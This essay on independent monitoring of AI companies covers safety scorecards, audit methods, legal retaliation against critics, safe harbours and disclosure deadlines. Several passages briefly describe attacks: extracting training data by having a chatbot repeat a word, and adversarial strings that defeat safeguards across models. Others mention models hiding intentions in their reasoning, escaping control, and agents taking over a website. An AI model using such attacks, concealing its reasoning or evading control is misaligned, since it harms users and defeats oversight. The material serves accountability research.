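The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. But answering also gives the panel more evidence of good practice, and taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify what the companies report, so it has to assume official reports are true.

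Another of the ten indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could have sound reasons for refusing to sign, and its refusal reveals little about how openly it shares information. One indicator won't change an overall score much, but this one gives low-scoring companies an easy reason to dismiss the whole assessment.

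The French company Mistral, which came last, said that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some force for indicators such as preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have a copy, but none for indicators such as whistleblower protection. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

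Small changes in score mean little, because the Institute added indicators and a reviewer between the two editions, and either could explain a rise from 2.64 to 2.66. xAI's score fell by almost half, which is harder to dismiss, though the company also skipped the survey for the first time. The results that hold for every company are probably more useful, such as none of them getting better than a D+ for existential safety.

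Scorecards seem to get some companies to disclose more. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition. The Institute said that their answers gave the public important new information. In its 2026 survey, the Institute also asked companies to describe any financial ties to their outside evaluators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on disclosure, lets them respond to draft scores.

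#### AI Lab Watch

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, without funding or an organisation behind him, launched AI Lab Watch, one of the earliest scorecards. The website listed what AI companies should do for safety and scored them on it. Soon afterwards he reported that the companies made little use of outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety believed that it regularly had early access to new models. The only recent case of such access Stein-Perlman could find was that Google DeepMind had given AISI minimal access.

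A reader then pointed out that he had missed one. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro described outside groups that had tested the model for several weeks and could turn off its safety filters. Stein-Perlman corrected the post, and his main conclusion still held. But a monitor who relies on documents can easily miss a practice that a company describes deep inside a technical report. The finding is now out of date, since four leading companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026.

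*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) presented a rebuilt version of the site. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. Numbers get attention that a list of facts wouldn't, but they also suggest more precision than one person's judgement can supply. The site was last updated in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute has since added the site's record of the companies' safety research to the Index and extended it to later work and more companies.

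### Does public criticism change products?

The best evidence that it does is several years old and comes from software that analyses faces. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Most existing test sets contained mainly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

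For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again in August 2018. They also ran them through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't tested. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first study | Darker-skinned women, first study | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
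|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group for whom the study had found the worst results. Amazon and Kairos, which had received no such criticism, had error rates for that group similar to the named companies' original rates.

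This pattern fits the view that public criticism caused the improvements, but other explanations are possible. The most serious problem is that Amazon and Kairos have no "before" figures. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point, in which case being named made no difference. The researchers also didn't assign companies to the two groups at random, and five companies is a very small sample. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, so the named companies might have released better versions anyway.

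The companies may also have improved more at the test than at the task. They knew what kind of photographs the researchers had used and could have collected similar ones for training. IBM tested its new version on a comparable set of faces and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17.0% in the follow-up. When results depend so much on who runs the test and with what settings, a company can easily get the number it prefers to report.

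Even so, naming the companies most likely sped up repairs to the specific fault the study measured. The errors fell sharply, they fell most where the criticism was most severe, and IBM and Microsoft responded publicly to the study. General progress explains the overall trend better than it explains all three facts together.

Later research mostly agrees with that narrow conclusion. Raji and other researchers warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that companies may improve only on the task an audit measures. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Samuel Dooley and colleagues tested systems that detect whether a picture contains a face, including commercial ones from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When the researchers degraded the pictures, the systems made more errors on people with darker skin. The well-known fixes to gender classification hadn't removed this related fault. Abeba Birhane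 and colleagues reviewed audits by many kinds of organisation in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024) and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

None of this transfers easily to chatbots. The error rate of a face classifier is one number that a company can lower with better training data. A chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm in long conversations is much harder to measure, and a company can fix the published examples without changing the underlying behaviour. To find out whether its criticism worked, a monitor should therefore keep some of its prompts secret for the retest. Before publishing, it should also test a few companies that it doesn't plan to name, which would provide the baseline figures that *Actionable Auditing* lacked.

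### How companies respond

Companies often fix a product while disputing the method used to test it. Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini's face study tested how well its product guessed someone's gender, which differs from recognising who they are, and didn't use the settings Amazon recommends to police. The first objection was accurate but didn't explain why Amazon's product made so many more mistakes on darker-skinned women. In June 2020, amid protests against police violence, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software.

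Companies can also make further testing harder. The artist Reid Southen said Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned his accounts after he published outputs that closely resembled film stills. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook. Meta said the tool gave an incomplete picture, and offered a replacement to researchers who applied for access. Whatever its reasons, a company that restricts access in these ways ends up deciding who may study its product.

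The three best-known cases of companies taking action against critics follow. Social media companies acted in the first two, but their legal arguments apply equally to AI products.

For the NYU Ad Observatory, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers could then study who had targeted whom, which Facebook's public archive didn't fully reveal. Facebook told them to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, which also cut off their access to the archive and to CrowdTangle.

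Facebook said that the extension collected data without authorisation, including data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and that its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect privacy. Privacy was a reasonable concern, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal had begun with an academic who harvested Facebook data. But the researchers said that they didn't collect users' private information, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and supported them. Within days, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection contradicted Facebook's legal explanation, writing that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. By then, the researchers had already lost their access.

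**X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), 2023 to the present.** CCDH published reports saying that hate speech and misinformation had flourished on X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it. X sued in July 2023, accusing the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X's legal claims concerned how CCDH had obtained its data. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, explains that X accused the group of breaking the platform's terms of service by scraping, or using software to collect posts automatically. X did not sue for defamation, which would have made the truth of the reports a central issue.

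In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Gurakar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision as protecting researchers and journalists who criticise social media companies. X appealed. In the latest known step, Nayar reports, EFF and other organisations filed a brief asking the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. The dismissal therefore encourages other monitors but does not guarantee them protection, especially if they break a company's terms to gather data.

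A company can also sue a critic in another country. X is suing Media Matters, a watchdog group that had criticised it, for defamation in Ireland. A Californian judge blocked that suit, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long before bringing the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A small monitor that publishes worldwide may need prompt legal advice in more than one country.

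**OpenAI and its nonprofit critics, 2025.** Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing the company over its move away from nonprofit control. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Field's *Nonprofits That Lobbied to Regulate OpenAI Face Legal Subpoenas* names The Midas Project and Johnston among the recipients. They had published reports on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company. Other recipients included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group campaigning for AI regulation.

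Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask this of some groups, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Johnston said that his group had never received money from Musk, and its subpoena went far beyond financial records. It also covered the group's communications about OpenAI's restructuring, including those with journalists and former employees. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that it "doesn't seem great".

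OpenAI's stated reason could justify a narrow request about funding, but not a request for a watchdog's conversations with sources, because people will stop talking to a watchdog that may have to reveal what they said. The dispute also complicates later monitoring, because Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the panel that grades OpenAI for the AI Safety Index. OpenAI's second place in July 2026 doesn't suggest a grudge, but a company that got a worse grade after such a dispute could plausibly claim bias.

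Facebook and X based their complaints on how the monitors had collected data. Monitors can limit that risk by following the rules when they collect data and recording how they got each piece of evidence. OpenAI's subpoenas are harder to guard against because The Midas Project had worked largely from public documents. Even a monitor that wins in court, or never becomes a defendant, can spend months and a large part of its budget on legal work.

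### A safe harbour for good-faith research

Most AI companies' terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards or producing harmful content. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to attempt what these terms forbid. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A ban can end a project even if the company does not intend to sue.

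The three researchers were part of a larger group that in 2024 asked companies to make two promises to outsiders who test models in good faith, respect users' privacy and follow rules for reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing, or at least to let an independent body review the suspension. Software companies had offered security researchers similar legal protection for years. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the group examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside AI research.

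Some companies had partial protections. OpenAI had widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the group thought its scope was still unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That condition removes much of the protection, because researchers need it most when their findings have annoyed the company.

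In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can adopt to protect researchers. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. CyberScoop reports that they also commit not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorised work. The protection covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which older agreements on security research often didn't clearly protect.

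Companies that use HackerOne don't have to adopt its AI safe harbour. Each can choose that one, the older one for ordinary security research, or both. Companies that adopt the AI version can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. A researcher therefore has to check the company's profile before starting and save a dated copy. They also have to read which products the programme covers, because a company's promise about its website may not extend to its latest model.

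A safe harbour would have been most useful to someone in Southen's position, who had only published what a product produced. It would have helped the NYU researchers only if it had covered data collected by volunteers. It would not have helped The Midas Project, which reads public documents and publishes complaints, and so doesn't need permission to test anything. Monitors that track promises or publish scorecards depend instead on courts to narrow excessive subpoenas and dismiss suits that punish criticism, preferably before the monitors' legal bills become damaging.

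## Giving the company notice and a chance to reply

A monitor that does not need permission to publish can still benefit from showing the company its findings first. Zach Stein-Perlman and Obsolete both had to amend what they had published, and giving the company a chance to reply can catch such errors before publication. It is hard, however, to accept factual corrections from the company without letting it negotiate the conclusions.

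### The procedure in order

1. Send the facts and the method. The company should get each factual claim, the transcripts or documents behind it, the product version and settings, and the scoring rules. It should also learn the substance of any accusation, or it can't answer it. The monitor can keep its grade, its recommendations and some of its test prompts to itself.
2. Set a date. The first message should say when corrections are due, when the monitor will publish, and what would justify a delay.
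3. Accept evidence about facts. A server log or a dated document can change a number. If the company merely dislikes a definition or the emphasis, it can say so in its reply.
4. Log every change. The log gives the old wording, the new wording, who asked for the change and what evidence they gave. It should include the requests that the monitor refused.
5. Publish the reply next to the findings, in full, up to a length set in advance. If the reply makes new factual claims, the monitor should check them and add a short response.
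6. Publish on the date whatever the answer. Silence is no reason to wait, and neither is a promise to look into the problem.

If the monitor has signed a contract for access, its terms may restrict some of these steps.

A company that receives notice can announce its own version of events first, fix only the examples it was shown, or close the accounts the monitor used for testing. The monitor should therefore save all its evidence before it sends anything. But notice can also help the monitor if the company sues. English courts have long treated a publisher's request for comment as a factor in deciding whether the publisher can use a public-interest defence against a defamation claim.

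### Three ways to disclose a security flaw

Computer security researchers have argued about notice for decades, because publishing a flaw can both warn users and help attackers. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything immediately. Users learn of the danger and the company has to act, but attackers get the details before a fix exists. Under private disclosure, the researcher tells only the company, which decides when or whether the public finds out. Under coordinated disclosure with a deadline, the researcher tells the company privately first but sets the publication date.

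For over a decade, Google's researchers let companies decide when flaws in their software would be made public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team now gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install the update. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes that day.

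Under the policy, a company that can fix a flaw within 14 days after the 90-day deadline may get a grace period, with publication on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets 7 days instead of 90 and may get 3 more.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so. The announcement names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that fixes often have to pass through several companies. A chipmaker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips send it to their customers.

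Companies usually meet the deadlines. By 29 July 2025, Google's Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a fix. It had extended the deadline in 10 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, whose deadline it extended to 216 days.

The team also applies its policy to its own employer. Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 closed reports from 2026 as of its 3 November update, and only three had taken longer than 90 days. Six more reports were still open past their deadline, five of them about Google's Android or Pixel products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* records longer delays, including 148 days for a flaw reported to Meta and about 200 days for three flaws in BigWave, a component of Google's Pixel phones. A monitor can publish overdue cases in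 the same way even if it has no power to compel a fix.

### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly companies fixed flaws before and after the public learned of them. Disclosure made a company that hadn't yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. Companies also responded faster to more serious flaws.

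The flaws made public were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how fast companies fixed them. The data are also old, covering 2001 to 2003 according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted them. Finally, the study measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of publication.

Project Zero's record is better evidence about deadlines, but it has no comparison group. The team reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled how often it released security updates, but acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. The faster responses may therefore be partly due to companies delaying work on flaws that other people reported. Deadlines probably speed up fixes overall, since the alternative that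 Google tried for a decade went so badly, but no comparable study shows how much they would speed up an AI company.

### Reporting flaws in AI

Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outsiders would report flaws on a standard form that records the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and who could be harmed. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept more than traditional security flaws and include a safe harbour for researchers. A central body would pass each report to everyone affected, since a researcher may not know which other companies have the same problem.

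*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on seven measures of what they disclose about monitoring after release, including whether they clearly explain how outsiders can report flaws. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven. A monitor with a finding about one of these companies has to try its press office, its lawyers or any staff it can reach, and keep a record of each attempt.

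AI flaws differ from software security flaws in several ways, most importantly in that they often can't be fully patched. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually began to reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. As they pointed out, a company can block that request with a filter, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different request may bring it out.

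Because a chatbot's answers vary, a fix may only reduce the rate of bad replies, for example from 40% to 5%. It may also make the chatbot refuse harmless questions, and the problem may return in the next model. A monitor therefore has to decide in advance what counts as fixed, such as fewer than 1 bad reply in 100 on prompts the company hasn't seen.

Several companies may share a flaw. Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), used open models to find strings of text that defeat safeguards, and some of those strings worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Telling only one company would leave the others' users exposed. Open models pose another problem because their developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

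Longpre's central body could help here, but Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. If a monitor has confirmed a flaw in three companies' products, it is probably simplest to tell all three on the same day and give them the same deadline. A central body would be more useful when nobody knows how widespread the flaw is.

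Attackers can also use AI flaws more easily than software flaws. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw makes little difference to attackers, since it usually gives them only one part of what they need and the rest takes skill and money. But anyone can paste a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. A monitor can deal with this by reporting how often the safeguards fail without publishing the exact prompts.

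Finally, AI companies often dispute whether something is a flaw. Such disputes are rare in software. Schoen (2022) reports that companies declined to fix only 14 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported to them between 2019 and 2021. When a company says it won't fix something, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the company's response. The same rule suits most AI findings. If a company says that its chatbot is behaving as intended, it doesn't need time for a fix, which is the main reason to delay publication.

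### How replies changed the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few monitors have recorded how much a company's participation alters their results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful exception because its team has changed how companies take part. The Index uses 100 indicators, each worth one point, to score what AI companies disclose about their models. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford HAI, 2023) announced the first edition, by researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and elsewhere.

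| Edition | How the team gathered information | Companies that submitted reports | Companies scored | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The team searched public sources, then let companies contest their scores | None | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Companies submitted reports, which could contain new information | 14 of the 19 contacted | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Companies submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six that didn't | 7 of the 23 contacted | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

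Much of the rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 came from information that companies published in response to the team's request. On average, each company made something new public on 16.6 indicators. An easier test can't explain the rise, because the indicators were the same in both years. A different set of companies can't explain it either, because the eight that the team scored both times gained 19 points on average.

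Some of this was a real gain in openness, as several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. In other cases, companies earned points by reporting more clearly what they had been doing all along, such as not using human labour to create training data. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean that the companies had become more willing to reveal anything awkward. The 14 companies had also volunteered, so their average score probably overstates how open the industry was.

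The drop to 40.7, which Wan and colleagues present as a decline in transparency, is harder to interpret because they had also rewritten most of the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only 9 were unchanged. Some had become stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have.

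Fewer companies also took part, but this explains only some of the drop. Mistral and Anthropic both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, yet Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic only 5. Meta submitted reports in both years and lost 29.

The best evidence that companies became less open is that AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and that fewer companies described the stages of training than before. Comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators would have been a fairer, though narrow, test of the trend.

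In 2025 the team sent all 13 companies their draft scores, including those that hadn't submitted a report, and gave them a week for a first response. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the mean score by 9.71 points, from about 31. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

A gain that large doesn't show that the companies talked the team into higher scores, because the team knew that it missed things. It had an AI agent search the same public sources for the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, and the agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company. The humans found information that the agent had missed on an average of 8 indicators. If careful researchers overlook this much, a monitor that publishes without asking for corrections will probably be unfair to some companies.

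However, replies are likely to push scores up even when everyone is honest. A company will object if it was denied a point it deserved, but it has little reason to mention one it received by mistake, so the monitor has to look for those mistakes itself. If the monitor accepts a looser reading of a rule for one company, it should also apply that reading to all the others. Wan and colleagues changed a few scores to keep their criteria consistent between companies.

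The 2025 edition also shows why a monitor should choose whom to assess before it asks for cooperation. If some companies can avoid a bad score by declining, those that expect one will decline. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part in 2025 and weren't scored, although the team had scored Microsoft in 2024. One company told the team that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all did so. By contrast, xAI and Midjourney submitted nothing but were still scored, and they tied for the lowest score, 14.

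### A sample timetable

Suppose a monitor opens accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds on a popular chatbot and holds 50 long conversations about self-harm. In 22 of them, the chatbot eventually explains how to hide injuries from parents. The table gives two suggested timetables, a standard one for findings like this and a shorter one for imminent harm.

| Step | Standard | Imminent harm |
|---|---|---|
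| Monitor sends its claims, transcripts, method and dates | Day 0 | Day 0, by phone as well as email |
| If nobody has confirmed receipt, monitor tries other contacts | Day 2 | Same day |
| Monitor makes a first public statement | Day 7: a report exists, no details | Day 1: a warning to users, no prompts |
| Company's corrections are due | Day 14 | Day 3 |
| Monitor repeats disputed tests and updates the log | Days 15–20 | Day 4 |
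| Company's reply is due | Day 25 | Day 6 |
| Monitor publishes findings, reply and log | Day 30 | Day 7 |
| Monitor tests again with prompts it held back, and publishes the result | Day 60 | Day 37 |

The standard timetable is much shorter than Project Zero's. An AI company can often change a filter or a chatbot's instructions without waiting for customers to install anything, and OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear within days of a critical report. The main difference is that secrecy about a software flaw can protect users from attackers, whereas these teenagers are at risk from the product itself, and their parents can't do anything about a danger they haven't heard of. If a monitor finds a technique that gets weapon instructions out of a model, it should withhold the technique for 90 days or longer but still publish on day 30 that the safeguards can fail.

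The shorter timetable, modelled on Project Zero's seven-day rule, applies when the product is already hurting people or is likely to before day 30. The company gets less time to check the facts, so the first warning should include only what the transcripts prove. If the monitor learns that a particular person is in danger, it should contact the emergency services at once.

On day 10 of the standard timetable, the company sends logs showing that 8 of the 50 conversations ran on a version of the chatbot it has since withdrawn. That version gave harmful advice in 5 of the 8. Because this is factual evidence, the monitor repeats those 8 conversations on the current version and gets harmful advice in 3. The total number of conversations with harmful advice falls from 22 to 20 (44% to 40%), and the monitor records both figures and the reason for the change in the log.

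The company also argues that advice on hiding injuries isn't harmful, because teenagers have a right to privacy. That is a dispute about the monitor's definition of harmful advice, so the monitor doesn't change the figure and prints the argument in the company's reply. When the company asks the monitor to replace "failed to protect" with "has room to improve", the monitor refuses and logs the request.

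On day 28 the company announces that a new model, due on day 40, will solve the problem, and asks the monitor to wait. Project Zero might grant a short extension in such a case, but here waiting would leave teenagers using the current model without a warning. The monitor publishes on day 30, mentioning the promised model, and tests that model on day 60.

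## Offering cooperation while keeping public criticism

The timetable above covers a single finding, but monitors and companies usually deal with each other again. A company that answers honestly and is only attacked for it will say less next time, and one that lies and gets away with it will probably lie again. The argument for offering cooperation while criticising in public depends on these later dealings. Political scientists developed it for government inspectors long before anyone monitored AI.

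### Regulation as a repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. John Scholz used this game in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) to describe firms and the agencies that inspect them. A firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules where it expects to get away with it. An inspector can overlook technical breaches and concentrate on serious ones, or penalise every breach. Each side is tempted to exploit the other's goodwill, so if they meet only once, neither expects the other to cooperate, and they end up in legal fights that leave both worse off than good faith would have.

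Repeated meetings change this because each side can respond to what the other did last time. Scholz drew on Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the most successful program, "tit for tat", cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Scholz recommended that inspectors do much the same. In a 1991 study of workplace safety, he reported that enforcement reduced injuries more in American states where it was more cooperative, though other differences between the states might explain the result.

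In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned the idea into a procedure. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator escalates to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of the company's licence, and it returns to milder measures when the company repairs the damage. Persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator could go further, so the heaviest sanctions are useful even if the regulator almost never imposes them.

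A monitor outside government can't copy this exactly. If it treats publication as the punishment, it has to reward good behaviour by hiding true findings, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring. It should publish its findings however the company behaves, and vary how far it trusts and helps the company:

1. At first, the monitor shares its concerns early and accepts staff explanations on minor points.
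2. If answers are late or evasive, it asks for documents instead of explanations and sets dates.
3. If the company hid evidence or broke a promise, the monitor reports that publicly and lowers any grade that relied on the company's word.
4. If the company keeps doing so, the monitor gives it only the standard right of reply and does more of its testing without consent.
5. Finally, the monitor takes its evidence to someone with legal or commercial power over the company, such as an attorney general or a large customer.

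The company can return to a less adversarial relationship with the monitor by repairing the fault, explaining how it happened and passing a new check. The monitor should announce these conditions in advance, because a company that expects hostility whatever it does has no reason to repair anything.

### How patient the company has to be

The threat of hostility deters cheating only if the company cares enough about later rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gets 5 in a round in which it cheats a cooperative monitor, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both are hostile. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 next time is worth $\delta$ now. This weight is lower if the company is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

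If the company always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, for a total of $3/(1-\delta)$. If it cheats and the monitor is hostile forever from the next round, it gets $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, which means $\delta \ge 0.5$.

If the monitor doesn't notice for two rounds, the company collects 5 twice before the hostility starts, for a total of $5 + 5\delta + \delta^2/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation then requires $\delta^2 \ge 0.5$, so the threshold for $\delta$ rises to about 0.71. With a delay of $k$ rounds, the condition is $\delta^k \ge 0.5$.

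The monitor may also miss some cheating. If it notices each round of cheating by the next round with probability $p$, the condition becomes $\delta \ge 1/(1+p)$. The table gives the thresholds for these cases and for a monitor that forgives after a fixed period.

| Monitor's response to cheating | Lowest weight on the next round that deters it |
|---|---|
| Permanent hostility from the next round | 0.50 |
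| Permanent hostility after two unseen rounds | 0.71 |
| Permanent hostility after four unseen rounds | 0.84 |
| Permanent hostility, with a 10% chance of noticing each round | 0.91 |
| Three rounds of hostility from the next round, then forgiveness | 0.54 |
| Two rounds of hostility from the next round, then forgiveness | 0.62 |
| One round of hostility from the next round, then forgiveness | 1.00 |

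Forgiving a company weakens deterrence only slightly if the monitor doesn't forgive too soon. One round of hostility takes away the 2 that the company gained by cheating, so a company that discounts the future at all would still come out ahead. With three rounds, the threshold for deterrence is close to that for permanent hostility. A monitor should therefore keep up its stricter checks for several reviews after a company has hidden something, even if the company apologises immediately.

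Delay matters much more. The company gives the round in which punishment begins a weight of $\delta^k$, which has to be at least one half. Reviewing an opaque company every quarter instead of every year achieves nothing if the monitor still needs a year to discover what happened. The monitor does better to shorten the time to discovery, for example by having the company report incidents by a fixed deadline or by giving staff a protected way to contact the monitor. It can also have the company deposit dated records every month, which makes them harder to rewrite after a problem is discovered.

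Heavier punishment could make up for slow discovery, but to bring the threshold back to 0.5 after a two-round delay, the company's payoff from mutual hostility would have to fall from 1 to −3. Few monitors can do that much damage. Critics and journalists can instead help by finding problems sooner, as reporters did with the German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over.

### Where the game misleads

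In the game, the monitor eventually learns whether the company cheated. Real companies can also tell a monitor something false by mistake. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A monitor following the rule of permanent hostility would have ended a useful relationship over an error that the company had helped to uncover.

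The game also assumes that the company must keep playing against the same monitor. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company that can replace a strict evaluator with one that doesn't know about its past cheating will care little about the next round. Monitors can counter this by publishing what each company promised, answered and refused, so that its next evaluator has that record from the start.

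Two players can also cooperate at someone else's expense. The game includes no payoff for the public, and the company could get its payoff of 3 from a friendly monitor that asks nothing difficult. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that repeated dealings make cooperation possible but also make capture easier.

Most seriously for AI, punishment in later rounds is no use if the first round ends in catastrophe. The prospect of a harsh review next year may deter a company from hiding an embarrassing test result, but it is a poor safeguard against a model that could escape the company's control this year. A company under intense competitive pressure may also care very little about next year. To prevent a catastrophe, a monitor needs evidence before the company acts, and somebody needs the power to stop the company.

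### Critics and partners

The same monitor doesn't have to both cooperate with companies and criticize them publicly. Environmental groups have long divided these roles among themselves, and Thomas Lyon titled his collection of research on how such groups deal with business *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010). In *Shades of Green* (2009), Andrew Hoffman contrasts "dark green" groups such as Greenpeace, which confront companies, with "bright green" groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund, which work with them.

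In the late 1980s, grassroots campaigners led by the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste attacked McDonald's over its foam burger boxes. In August 1990, McDonald's set up a joint task force with the Environmental Defense Fund. The Fund took no money from the company and could add its own statement to the final report if the two disagreed. That November, McDonald's announced that it would replace the foam boxes with paper-based wrapping. The campaigners gave McDonald's a reason to act and the task force helped it choose what to do, but one case can't show whether either would have succeeded alone.

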